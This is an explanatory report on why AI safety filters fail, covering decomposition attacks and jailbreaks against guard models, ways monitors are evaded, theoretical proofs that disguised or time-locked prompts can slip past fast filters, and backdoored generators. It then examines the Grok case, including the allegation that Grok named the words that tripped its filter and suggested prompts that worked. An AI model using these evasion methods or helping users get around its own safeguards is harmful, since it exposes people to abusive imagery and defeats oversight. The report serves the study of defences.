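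In a 2024 study, Glukhov and colleagues measured how much this matters. They took biology and chemistry questions from WMDP, a benchmark of harmless proxies for weapons knowledge, and kept only those that the guard model Llama Guard 3 flagged. A small language model then queried a larger one for the answers, while Llama Guard 3 checked every prompt and answer. The small model either split the question into harmless-looking parts or used an established automated jailbreak.

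| Small model and method | Leak, biology | Leak, chemistry | Flags per attack, biology / chemistry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, split questions | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.34 / 0.30 |
| Mistral-7B, jailbreak | 0.43 | 0.32 | 1.15 / 2.07 |
| Llama-8B, split questions | 0.59 | 0.38 | 0.03 / 0.11 |
| Llama-8B, jailbreak | 0.28 | 0.16 | 0.13 / 0.58 |

Splitting the questions extracted more information and raised fewer flags, although the difference for Mistral in chemistry is not statistically significant. An attack typically took six exchanges, so even an operator who banned accounts after a single flag would have missed most of the split-question attacks. The choice of questions probably favored splitting, because the guard flagged all of them when someone asked them directly.

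Leaks also add up. If the answers are independent in the sense the proof requires, six answers can together leak six times the limit for one. To keep the total at 0.3, the operator in the earlier example could allow only 0.05 per question, and honest users would get about 4 percent of their answers.

Someone who splits a harmful task into separate requests still has to know how to divide it and combine the results. Glukhov and colleagues (2023) point out that a model that supplies only the letters of the alphabet gives the user no new information. Splitting is therefore less dangerous when novices do it than when the person already understands most of the task or has a capable program to plan it.

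A detector that records earlier requests can catch many of these attacks. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports that a standard monitor caught nearly all attacks whose steps were in a single context, with modest false positive rates. When the steps were spread across different user accounts, it caught only 20 percent. The paper proposes monitoring across accounts.

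*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when the operator can't tell which accounts belong together. Suppose three accounts each ask for one harmless part of a harmful program. They could belong to three strangers or to one person who combines the answers elsewhere. The operator's records are identical in both cases, so any rule based on those records must lead to the same decisions.

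In one study, researchers built 91 programming tasks that language models refuse when asked directly. They divided the tasks into 365 smaller functions and collected 11,393 harmless requests for the same functions. They allowed each defense to block at most 1 percent of these requests and 0.5 percent of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defenses stopped the attacks within those limits. On unfamiliar kinds of task, at least 99 percent of attacks succeeded on the first attempt and all succeeded within two.

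In theory, the operator has an advantage if honest users ask for these functions from long-standing accounts and attackers use new ones, because it can treat new accounts more strictly. This advantage disappears once attackers can keep retrying and learn from the operator's decisions. In the experiments, an attacker that learned this way succeeded 99.4 percent of the time, compared with 47.2 percent for one that used a fixed approach.

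The results depend on the attacker having accounts that the operator can't link to each other. Sun and colleagues conclude that an effective defense needs something beyond the requests, such as reliable identity checks, a cost for new accounts or control over how people use the answers. Identity checks reduce privacy and exclude some legitimate users, so the choice of defense is partly political.

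A monitor also can't work from a complete list of dangerous goals because, according to *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026), nobody can know all harmful intents in advance. To avoid rewarding early flags, the benchmark counts a flag only if it falls within a defined period ending when the agent carries out the harmful step. Otherwise a monitor could score well by flagging the first ambiguous request in every conversation.

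### Unfamiliar languages and formats

A detector learns from examples, and its errors usually increase when the input differs from them. Kramár and colleagues found that probes trained on short prompts can miss most attacks in very long ones, but a better design or longer training examples largely solved that problem. Attacks spread over several turns were harder to detect, even when the training data included such conversations. The researchers recommend combining a suitable design with varied training data, and acknowledge that multi-turn conversations and jailbreaks remain problems. Large language models are more general, so they handle unfamiliar input better, but they cost more to run.

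Language is another common source of errors. Shieldstral did much worse on Indonesian prompts than on English ones. *UbuntuGuard* (2026), a benchmark of safety policies for African languages, found that every family of guard models it tested scored highest on the English version, where gpt-oss-safeguard-20b reached 97.26 percent. The paper calls English scores a "deceptive ceiling" because they don't carry over to languages with little training data.

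The pattern is less regular for models' own refusals. *Why Do Safety Guardrails Degrade Across Languages?* (2026) tested 61 configurations of models from five closed families in ten languages and collected 1.9 million responses. Twenty-two of the configurations were more vulnerable in English than in languages with little training data. The study also found that models refuse different kinds of harm mainly through a shared mechanism. Native speakers confirmed that some of the most extreme differences between languages came from badly translated prompts. An operator therefore can't assume that a safeguard gets steadily worse as a language's training data gets scarcer, and should have native speakers check the test prompts.

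Developers don't necessarily need training data in every language. *CREST* (2025) groups 100 languages by similarity and trains one guard on translations into 13 widely used ones, one or two from each group. This saves a lot of work, but translation can't supply insults, euphemisms or political references that exist only in the target language, so developers need people who know the language to collect them.

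A detector can also miss a familiar harm when it appears in a new medium. OpenAI already filtered text for biological risks, but had to adapt its policy to cover infographics. Developers can close such gaps once they know about them, but the first users of a new format may find them first.

### People who try to get past the detector

Unfamiliar text usually reaches a detector by accident, whereas an attacker looks for text that the detector misclassifies. Tests with a fixed set of attacks show how a detector handles known methods. An adaptive test, in which attackers observe the results and change their approach, is much harder to pass.

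*Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2026) tested two small guards on a fixed collection of 1,097 public jailbreak prompts. Llama Guard 2 let 34 percent of the prompts through, and ShieldGemma 2B let 79 percent through. When each guard also checked the answers, 20 to 23 percent of the original prompts passed both checks with Llama Guard, depending on the generator, and 66 to 71 percent did with ShieldGemma. Some of the answers that passed may have been harmless, so these aren't rates of successful attacks. Both guards are also older and smaller than the best current ones.

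Stronger systems do far better against human attackers. Testers found few vulnerabilities in Anthropic's classifiers, for example. But the number they find depends on their skill, time and rewards, and on which questions count as forbidden. These tests also covered only one subject, weapons of mass destruction.

Kramár and colleagues report that their improvements to probes did not significantly lower the success rate of adaptive attacks. They cite researchers who consider such a reduction extremely difficult and perhaps impossible. They suggest combining probes with measures that apply to users.

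Repetition is part of the difficulty. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in $r$ attempts is

$$1-(1-p)^r$$

If attempts were independent, a detector that stops 90 percent of them would let at least one of 20 through 88 percent of the time. Real attempts aren't independent, because attackers learn from failures, but the operator can also learn from them and close the account after a few flags. Better engineering can make evasion slower and harder, but nobody has shown that it can prevent evasion entirely.

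### Whether harmfulness is undecidable

Glukhov and colleagues argued in 2023 that the problem is unsolvable in principle. They studied *semantic censorship*, which means blocking text for its meaning rather than for containing a listed word. A language model can write computer programs, and a program's meaning is what it does when it runs.

The argument relies on Rice's theorem, a 1953 result in the theory of computation. According to the theorem, if some programs have a behavioral property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every possible program, whether it has that property.

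As a simplified example, suppose a perfect detector could recognize every program that deletes a user's files. If someone took a program that never deletes files and added an instruction to delete them once it finishes, the detector would flag the new program if and only if the original eventually finishes. The detector would then solve the halting problem, the question of whether an arbitrary program ever stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that, so such a detector cannot exist.

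The theorem rules out a detector that is always right, but not one that is usually right. It also permits a detector that blocks every program it can't verify, though this would block some harmless programs too. Antivirus software faces the same theoretical limit and is still useful. Strictly, the theorem applies to idealized computers with unlimited memory, as the researchers acknowledge. It is also about programs, so it doesn't cover an insult or a photograph.

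Their second result does apply to texts of limited length. It assumes that a model can rewrite its answer by any reversible rule a user specifies, and that a rewritten harmful text remains harmful if the user can reverse the rule. For any harmless-looking output, some rule would turn a harmful text into that output. A detector without information about which rules the user knows must therefore permit every output or none.

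This conclusion depends on a very demanding definition, under which a detector fails if it permits a text that some user might decode into something harmful. The researchers concede that the strict result doesn't apply to detectors that use the prompt as well as the output, as exchange classifiers do, and they did not consider methods that use a model's internal representations. They recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, where engineers routinely limit access and monitor users because perfect detection is impossible.

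### The cryptographic argument

Operators want a filter to run much faster and use much less compute than the generator it protects. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves that for some generators, no such filter can recognize all harmful prompts.

The proof makes these assumptions:

- The filter runs much faster than the generator. Its developers could test the generator while training the filter, but the filter has no access to the generator's weights.
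- There are many different innocent prompts, and the filter must let nearly all of them through.
- *Time-lock puzzles* exist. These are puzzles that someone can make quickly, but that nobody can solve without a long series of computing steps, even with many computers working at once.

One well-known puzzle, from 1996, uses repeated squaring:

$$f(n,r)=r^{2^t}\bmod n,\qquad n=pq$$

Here $p$ and $q$ are secret prime numbers, $r$ is a random starting number, $t$ sets the difficulty, and "mod $n$" means the remainder after division by $n$. With $n=55$, $r=2$ and $t=6$, the solver squares six times, keeping only the remainder each time, and gets 4, 16, 36, 31, 26 and finally 16. The maker knows that 55 is 5 × 11, so they can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent $2^6=64$ with its remainder after division by $(5-1)(11-1)=40$. That remainder is 24, and $2^{24}$ also leaves the remainder 16.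 If $t$ were a billion, the solver would need a billion squarings in a row, but the maker's exponent would still be below 40. Real puzzles use primes so large that there is no known practical way to find them from $n$.

The argument then has four steps:

1. The sender locks a harmful request inside a puzzle and converts the puzzle into a string that looks random to any fast program.
2. A program that writes innocent prompts makes random choices of wording. The sender uses the string for these choices, so the result reads like an ordinary prompt.
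3. A fast filter can't tell this prompt from an innocent one. If it could, it could also tell the puzzle from random numbers, which contradicts the assumption about puzzles.
4. The generator has more time. It recovers the string from the wording, solves the puzzle and answers the hidden request.

The last step needs a generator that behaves this way, and the researchers construct one for the proof. They call its behavior contrived in the 2025 version. So the theorem shows that filters of this kind can't protect every possible generator, but not that any product on the market would respond to such a prompt.

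Ball and colleagues reply that an outside filter has to work with any generator. They add that contrived weaknesses have become real before. In 2016, attackers used one in software on the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum to steal more than $60 million. Quanta Magazine's *Cryptographers Show That AI Protections Will Always Have Holes* (2025) describes a later attack that exploited the same difference in computing power against several commercial chatbots. Quanta presents it as an attack on external filters, but according to Ball and colleagues, it tested safeguards inside the models. Either way, the attack shows that the difference can matter in practice, but not that every filter must fail with existing models.

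A second theorem covers output filters, including those that run longer than the generator. It assumes that only a still longer computation, or events in the world, can reveal whether an output is harmful. The researchers give the example of a complex business plan that cuts costs by subtly excluding certain clients. They acknowledge that output filters are trivial to build when harm is easy to recognize in the answer. The theorem therefore has little bearing on a readable bomb recipe and is more relevant to plans whose consequences nobody can easily predict.

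The researchers also cover filters that rewrite prompts instead of blocking them. A hidden message can still get through such a filter if, like a robust watermark, it survives the permitted edits. Other papers have built on this work. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) restates the output result in a more general framework, and *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) emphasizes that filters with little time can't follow long chains of reasoning.

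### How well the replies hold up

The usual reply is that an imperfect detector can still be useful because it makes attacks harder. This is true of current systems, where finding a serious vulnerability can take experts many hours. But it doesn't hold under the proof's assumptions, because making a time-lock puzzle takes little time or computation. The reply depends on real generators behaving differently from the one constructed in the proof.

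Checking the answer is a stronger defense when the harm is easy to recognize. In the first theorem, only the prompt is disguised, and the generator answers the hidden request openly. An output filter or an exchange classifier could therefore catch a bomb recipe. To evade them, the attacker would also need the generator to disguise its answer.

Giving the detector more computation also avoids an assumption of the first theorem. A cascade doesn't automatically do this, because its fast first-stage text filter would pass the disguised prompt without sending it to the stronger detector. A slower review after the conversation could open the puzzle, since its contents stay hidden only for a limited time. The user would already have the answer, but the operator could close the account. The review could take about as much computation as running the generator again, so it would be practical only for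 a sample of traffic.

Ball and colleagues prove that if the generator and the attacker share a secret key, no filter can find the hidden requests in any realistic amount of computing time. An ordinary company has no reason to build such a generator, but someone could hide this behavior in a model that others download and trust.

Monitoring accounts is of limited help against the attack in this proof. If a fast filter can't tell one disguised prompt from an innocent one, a series of them will look innocent too. Real attackers are less careful, though. In a two-month test, *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* found that monitoring across accounts also caught jailbreaks, because attackers reused variants of the same prompts.

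Probes are more clearly outside the proof's scope, because they use the generator's activations and the proof assumes a filter with no access to the generator's internals. If the generator decodes a hidden request, it must do so in its own computation, where a probe might detect it. The probe would have to keep checking while the generator writes its answer, since the generator may not have decoded the request by the end of the prompt. Even then, a probe trained on ordinary attacks might not recognize the hidden request. Activations also don't help when someone spreads requests across unconnected accounts. Sun and colleagues show that nothing the service computes from the requests, including activations, can reveal who combines the answers elsewhere.

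Ball and colleagues conclude that resources for safety must match or exceed those for capability. That follows if the goal is a guarantee against every possible generator, but not if the goal is to stop most attacks on a known one, which Anthropic's probe cascade did with little overhead. They also argue, with firmer support, that government auditors should have access to the weights, because an outside auditor who can only send prompts to a company's model and examine the answers can't rule out hidden behavior of this kind.

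## The Grok image-editing case and the legal duty to build in safeguards

In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking its chatbot, Grok, to undress people in photographs, and Grok posted the results publicly. Grok had some safeguards, since it usually refused to produce nudity. The dispute is about what those safeguards covered and whether the company described them truthfully. A European Union ban in effect since December 2, 2026 can also make an image generator illegal for lacking reasonable safety measures.

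### From the editing tool to the lawsuits

xAI, which owned both Grok and X at the time, already offered an image and video tool called Grok Imagine with a preset "spicy mode". On December 29, according to Red Hot Cyber's *The Grok scandal* (2026), Elon Musk announced that users could edit any picture on X with a single click. Two days later he shared a Grok picture of himself in a bikini, and demand exploded. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, counted more than 4.4 million images from Grok's X account in the nine days from December 31, compared with 311,762 in the nine days before.

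*Grok under fire for sexualizing women and children's images* (Fatimah, 2026) quotes an early admission of "lapses in safeguards" posted from Grok's account. The chatbot answers users from the same account, so it's unclear whether anyone at xAI approved the wording.

On January 8 or 9, depending on the report, X limited the account's image creation to paying users. The number of images fell, but paying users could still make the same requests. On January 14, X introduced a block on the content itself. According to *Undressed Images Spur Regulators*, the block applied everywhere to edits that showed real people in revealing clothing, but applied to newly generated images of this kind only where they are illegal. Conger and colleagues found that Grok then largely ignored requests for bikinis, but still put women in leotards and one-piece bathing suits. The Grok app and website, where users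 could generate sexual content in private, had no such block.

In early February, Reuters found that Grok still made sexualized images of people even when users warned that the subjects had not consented (NDTV, *Virginia, Oregon Sue Musk's SpaceX Over Grok*). The Canadian Center for Child Protection later identified 65 cases in which Grok had created sexualized or exploitative images of children, all from before X stopped the account. The Indian Express describes more than 75 known abuse images that users posted on X between January and June. It doesn't attribute them to Grok, so they are evidence about X's upload filters, not about the generator.

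In November 2026, Virginia and Oregon sued SpaceX, which had bought xAI in February. Virginia filed on November 23, and reports differ on whether Oregon filed that day or the day before. They are the first states to sue over Grok, and both rely on consumer protection law. They mainly claim that the companies misled users about safety, so the states don't have to show that the law required any particular filter.

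Fox 5 DC's *Virginia sues SpaceX, X and xAI over explicit, child exploitation deepfakes* summarizes Virginia's allegations. The state claims that Musk personally pressed employees to loosen Grok Imagine's content restrictions while xAI trailed its competitors, and that the safety team had two or three people before the tool's launch. It also claims that limiting image editing to subscribers raised X's in-app purchase revenue by 18 percent in one day. State investigators who tested Grok shortly before the filing say it still turned ordinary photographs of real people into sexualized images without asking about consent. They also say that when a filter blocked a request, Grok's reply listed the words that had triggered the filter and offered alternative prompts that worked. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

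The company, whose AI division is now called SpaceX Super Intelligence (SpaceXSI), disputes this account. It says that automated screening reviews every prompt before generation and every image afterwards (Gantert, 2026, *Virginia, Oregon Sue SpaceX Over Grok’s ‘Spicy Mode’ And Sexual Deepfakes*). SpaceXSI also says that people who made such material deliberately broke its rules and worked around its safeguards, which it says it strengthened quickly and continues to adjust. It has sued some of those users.

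In January, Musk wrote that he was not aware of any naked images of minors from Grok: "Literally zero." The Internet Watch Foundation's *AI tool Grok used to create child sexual abuse imagery, watchdog says* (2026) provides evidence against this. The foundation's analysts found criminal imagery of children aged 11 to 13 that appeared to come from Grok, and users of a dark web forum boasted of using Grok Imagine to make topless pictures of girls that age.

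### Three million images, estimated from 20,000

The lawsuits cite an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a British nonprofit, that Grok generated about three million sexualized images in 11 days, including about 23,000 that appear to show children. CCDH based the estimate on a random sample of 20,000 images from the roughly 4.6 million that Grok produced between December 29 and January 8.

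OpenAI's language model GPT-4.1-mini judged whether each sampled picture was photorealistic, whether it was sexualized, and how old the people in it looked. Researchers then checked the images of children by hand. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the counts as 12,995 sexualized images, 101 of them apparently of children. CCDH scaled these up in proportion:

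$$\hat N=\frac{n}{20{,}000}\times 4.62\text{ million}$$

$n$ is the count in the sample. The results are 3,002,712 and 23,338, and each sampled image represents about 231 images. At the 95 percent confidence level, the sampling error for the larger figure is only about 30,000 images in either direction. The smaller figure rests on only 101 sampled images, and its range is roughly 19,000 to 28,000.

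The classifier's mistakes matter more for the larger figure. Red Hot Cyber reports an F1 score of 95 percent. The true number of sexualized images is the flagged number multiplied by $P/R$, where $P$ is precision and $R$ is recall. If the two are equal, the errors cancel out. But an F1 score of 95 percent is also consistent with a true number as low as about 2.7 million, if precision is about 90.5 percent and recall is 100 percent, or as high as about 3.3 million, if those values are reversed. For the count of images of children, the manual check removed false alarms but couldn't add images the model had missed.

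The definition of "sexualized" affects the interpretation even more. It includes people in underwear or swimwear, as well as sexual positions and sexual fluids. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* notes that CCDH did not look at the prompts, so its total mixes edits of real photographs with pictures of people who don't exist. According to SpaceDaily, the report also doesn't give how many images were made without the subject's consent.

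For the same reason, the 23,000 figure isn't an estimate of illegal images. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) calls all the images counted child sexual abuse material, which goes further than the definition supports. One of CCDH's examples is a child's "before-school selfie" that someone had Grok turn into a picture of her in a bikini. Whether that is a crime depends on the country and the picture, though it is plainly abusive.

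Two other analyses give similar results for adult women. Conger and colleagues used two AI models to analyze 525,000 images from the first week of January, checked a selection by hand, and conservatively estimated that 41 percent were sexualized images of women. In *Grok Unleashed*, Bouchaud studied 20,000 images from December 25 to January 1. Of these, 53 percent contained people in minimal attire, and 81 percent of those people appeared to be women. That is about 43 percent of all the images. The close match is partly luck, because the definitions and dates differ, but all three studies found that sexualized pictures made up a large part of the images Grok produced.

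### Which check failed

The first weakness was the policy. Grok typically refused to generate nude images but complied with requests to put the people in photographs in revealing clothes. A filter that applied this rule perfectly would still have allowed "put her in a bikini". Grok's behavior on X changed when X changed the rule in mid-January, which suggests that the earlier rule, and not just detector errors, had let many of these images through. Images of people in leotards still got through after the change, which shows how much depends on which clothes the rule covers. According to Anews, Virginia also alleges that the standing instructions Grok receives with every conversation were too permissive towards potentially harmful requests involving minors.

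The prompt check looks weak too. If Grok really names the words that triggered a filter and suggests others, the filter probably relies heavily on wording, and the chat model helps users get past it. A developer could fix this by training the chat model not to help users reword blocked prompts, or by adding a detector that checks the whole conversation.

A check on the uploaded photograph could have stopped edits of children before the generator ran, as OpenAI's check for GPT-4o was meant to do. Hash matching would not have been enough, because some users started from clothed photographs of known abuse victims, which lists of known abuse material would not normally contain. For adults, an image classifier can't solve the problem alone, because a photograph doesn't show whether the person in it has agreed to the edit. The product also needs a rule, such as allowing sexualized edits only of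 people who have given verified consent, or banning them entirely.

Detection was easiest at the output stage. CCDH's researchers used an ordinary commercial language model to find sexualized images after they were posted, and xAI could have run a similar model beforehand. Detectors usually have low precision when the harm is rare, but this would hardly have been a problem here. If 65 percent of images are sexualized, a detector with 95 percent recall and a 5 percent false positive rate has a precision of about 97 percent.

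SpaceXSI says that it screens every prompt and image, but its statement is in the present tense and doesn't show which checks were running in December 2025, what rules they applied, or how many violations they miss. Even if the statement is accurate, screening both prompts and images does little to stop images that the rules allow.

The restrictions of January 2026 also left gaps. The same company controlled the X account, the app and the website, but it introduced the new block only on X, so a user who was refused there could try again in the app.

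### A request detector in an hour

Willner (2026) argues in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale* that the prompt check was easy to build. In January he made a detector for requests to undress or sexualize real people, using real examples from X. He spent about 30 minutes on a solid first draft and another 30 on difficult cases. Finding examples took him longer than writing the policy.

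The detector uses CoPE, an open-weights language model with 9 billion parameters that takes a written policy as input along with each piece of content. Willner reports that it returns a label in under 200 milliseconds on one consumer graphics processor. He says the detector recognizes single-word commands such as "strip", euphemisms such as "show their natural state", hypothetical questions, and requests in several languages. It does not flag requests for new pictures of fictional characters, so an operator could use it without blocking all sexual content.

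Willner co-founded Zentropi, which sells the platform, so he has a commercial interest in this conclusion. He gives no error rates, and he acknowledges that he had not tested the detector on a second dataset, where he expects somewhat lower accuracy. A detector should do well on the examples used to refine it, so the experiment shows that a first version is quick to make but does not show how many requests it would miss.

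It is still useful evidence about December 2025. Most users weren't trying to hide what they wanted, so a detector that caught only plain requests would have stopped many of them. SpaceXSI's point that users change their tactics applies more to the months after a filter is in place. An hour's work wouldn't be enough then, because someone would have to keep finding new wordings and revising the policy. Willner concludes that platforms that allow this kind of harm have decided not to prevent it. The ease of building the detector supports that conclusion for the plainest requests, but it doesn't show what xAI's managers knew or intended.

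### When a missing safeguard makes a system illegal

The EU ban is an amendment to the AI Act, the Union's main law on artificial intelligence. It covers AI systems, such as "nudify" apps, that are meant for making sexual or intimate images of real people without their consent, or child sexual abuse material. A supplier can also break it by offering a system without reasonable safety measures against such content, even if the system has many legitimate uses, so the ban can apply to a general image editor such as Grok.

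The second rule resembles product safety law, under which a manufacturer can't sell a machine with an unguarded blade even though the machine is useful. Of two products that use the same generator, one could be illegal because it lacks working safeguards. The safeguards don't have to be inside the network, since the AI Act's prohibitions apply to systems and not just models, so filters on prompts and pictures should count. Violating the prohibitions can lead to a fine of up to 35 million euros or 7 percent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

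It is hard to decide what counts as reasonable. The standard can't require a detector to catch everything, because every detector misses something. But it must require more than having a filter, because otherwise a list of ten forbidden words would be enough. A regulator has to decide what error rate is acceptable, which test prompts to measure it on, and whether a company with millions of users has to do better than a small one.

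A developer also needs to know what proof of consent to ask for, and whether a picture of someone in a bikini counts as intimate. If it doesn't, the ban doesn't cover many of the images in CCDH's estimate. Developers who publish open weights have the further problem that users can remove any external filter. The European Commission's February 2025 guidelines on the Act's prohibited practices predate the new ban, so they can't cover these questions.

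Minnesota's law takes a different approach, which Gantert reports allows penalties of up to $500,000 for each unlawful access, download or use when a company's AI tool lets users expose the intimate parts of real people in photos or videos. xAI sued in July, arguing that the law is overbroad and could punish companies over harmless images. The company also said it would disable image editing for users in Minnesota. On September 4, a federal judge refused to suspend the law, but on October 2 an appeals court granted xAI an injunction while the appeal continues.

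A penalty for each harmful image gives companies a reason to remove the whole feature, because even a very good detector will miss some. A reasonableness standard gives them more reason to improve the detector, as long as they can find out in advance how good it has to be.

### What two other sets of rules ask of filters

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is less specific about filters. It is voluntary, and its chapter on safety and security applies only to the most capable models. Companies that sign this chapter, as xAI did, promise appropriate safety measures that hold up against deliberate attacks. The code's examples include monitoring and filtering inputs and outputs, cleaning the training data, and training the model to refuse, but it sets no error rate. Every signatory must assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons;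 loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Sexual deepfakes aren't one of the four, although signatories must also look for other large-scale risks.

China's national standard GB/T 45654-2025, in force since November 2025, applies to generative AI services for the public, covering both their training data and the finished service. Developers test the service with two banks of questions, and it should refuse at least 95 percent of those it is meant to refuse and no more than 5 percent of those it is meant to answer. The standard also describes keyword lists and classifiers for finding forbidden content. It is formally a recommendation, but Chinese regulators use its requirements when they assess services before launch.

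Limits on both kinds of error make the result easy to check and prevent a developer from passing the test by blocking everything. But even a strict-sounding threshold can let through many forbidden requests when a service has many users. If people made three million forbidden requests in 11 days and the service refused 95 percent of them, 150,000 would still succeed. The result also depends on the question bank, and the Chinese one reflects the state's list of forbidden content, which includes political speech. A bank of text questions would also be a poor test of an image editor, where the harm can come from combining a mild request with an innocent photograph.

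### The case for enforcing existing law

Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another prohibition. The Digital Services Act already requires very large online platforms to assess and reduce the risks of their services, including the spread of illegal content. X had published three annual risk reports without mentioning Grok as a possible risk in any of them. In one, it described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classified its spread as a low risk. Vergnolle argues that Grok is either part of X's service or a related system, so the reports should have covered it.

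The European Commission opened an investigation into this in January. Nairametrics' *EU launches new investigation into X over sexual deepfakes* (2026) lists the duties at issue, including sending the Commission a special risk assessment before adding features, such as Grok's, that critically change the platform's risks. If X skipped this step, it may have broken a law already in force before anyone used the editing tool. The case was still undecided in early December, when Vergnolle warned that weak enforcement in a case about child abuse would be a bad sign for enforcement on more contested kinds of content.

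American authorities also used existing laws, so lawmakers did not first have to define a reasonable filter. *Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (2026), from the California Attorney General, cites criminal law on child abuse material and the state's civil laws. Virginia and Oregon are using ordinary consumer protection statutes.

But the new EU ban can close two gaps in the existing laws. The Digital Services Act's duties to assess such risks apply to very large platforms and search engines, so they don't cover a small "nudify" website with no connection to a platform like X. Consumer protection law works best against a company that has made false promises, and a company that openly advertised an unfiltered undressing tool might not have misled anyone. For Grok, though, Vergnolle's objection is persuasive, because X already had duties that should have prompted it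 to examine the editing tool before launch. The new rule will have the same weakness if regulators don't test the safeguards that companies claim to have.
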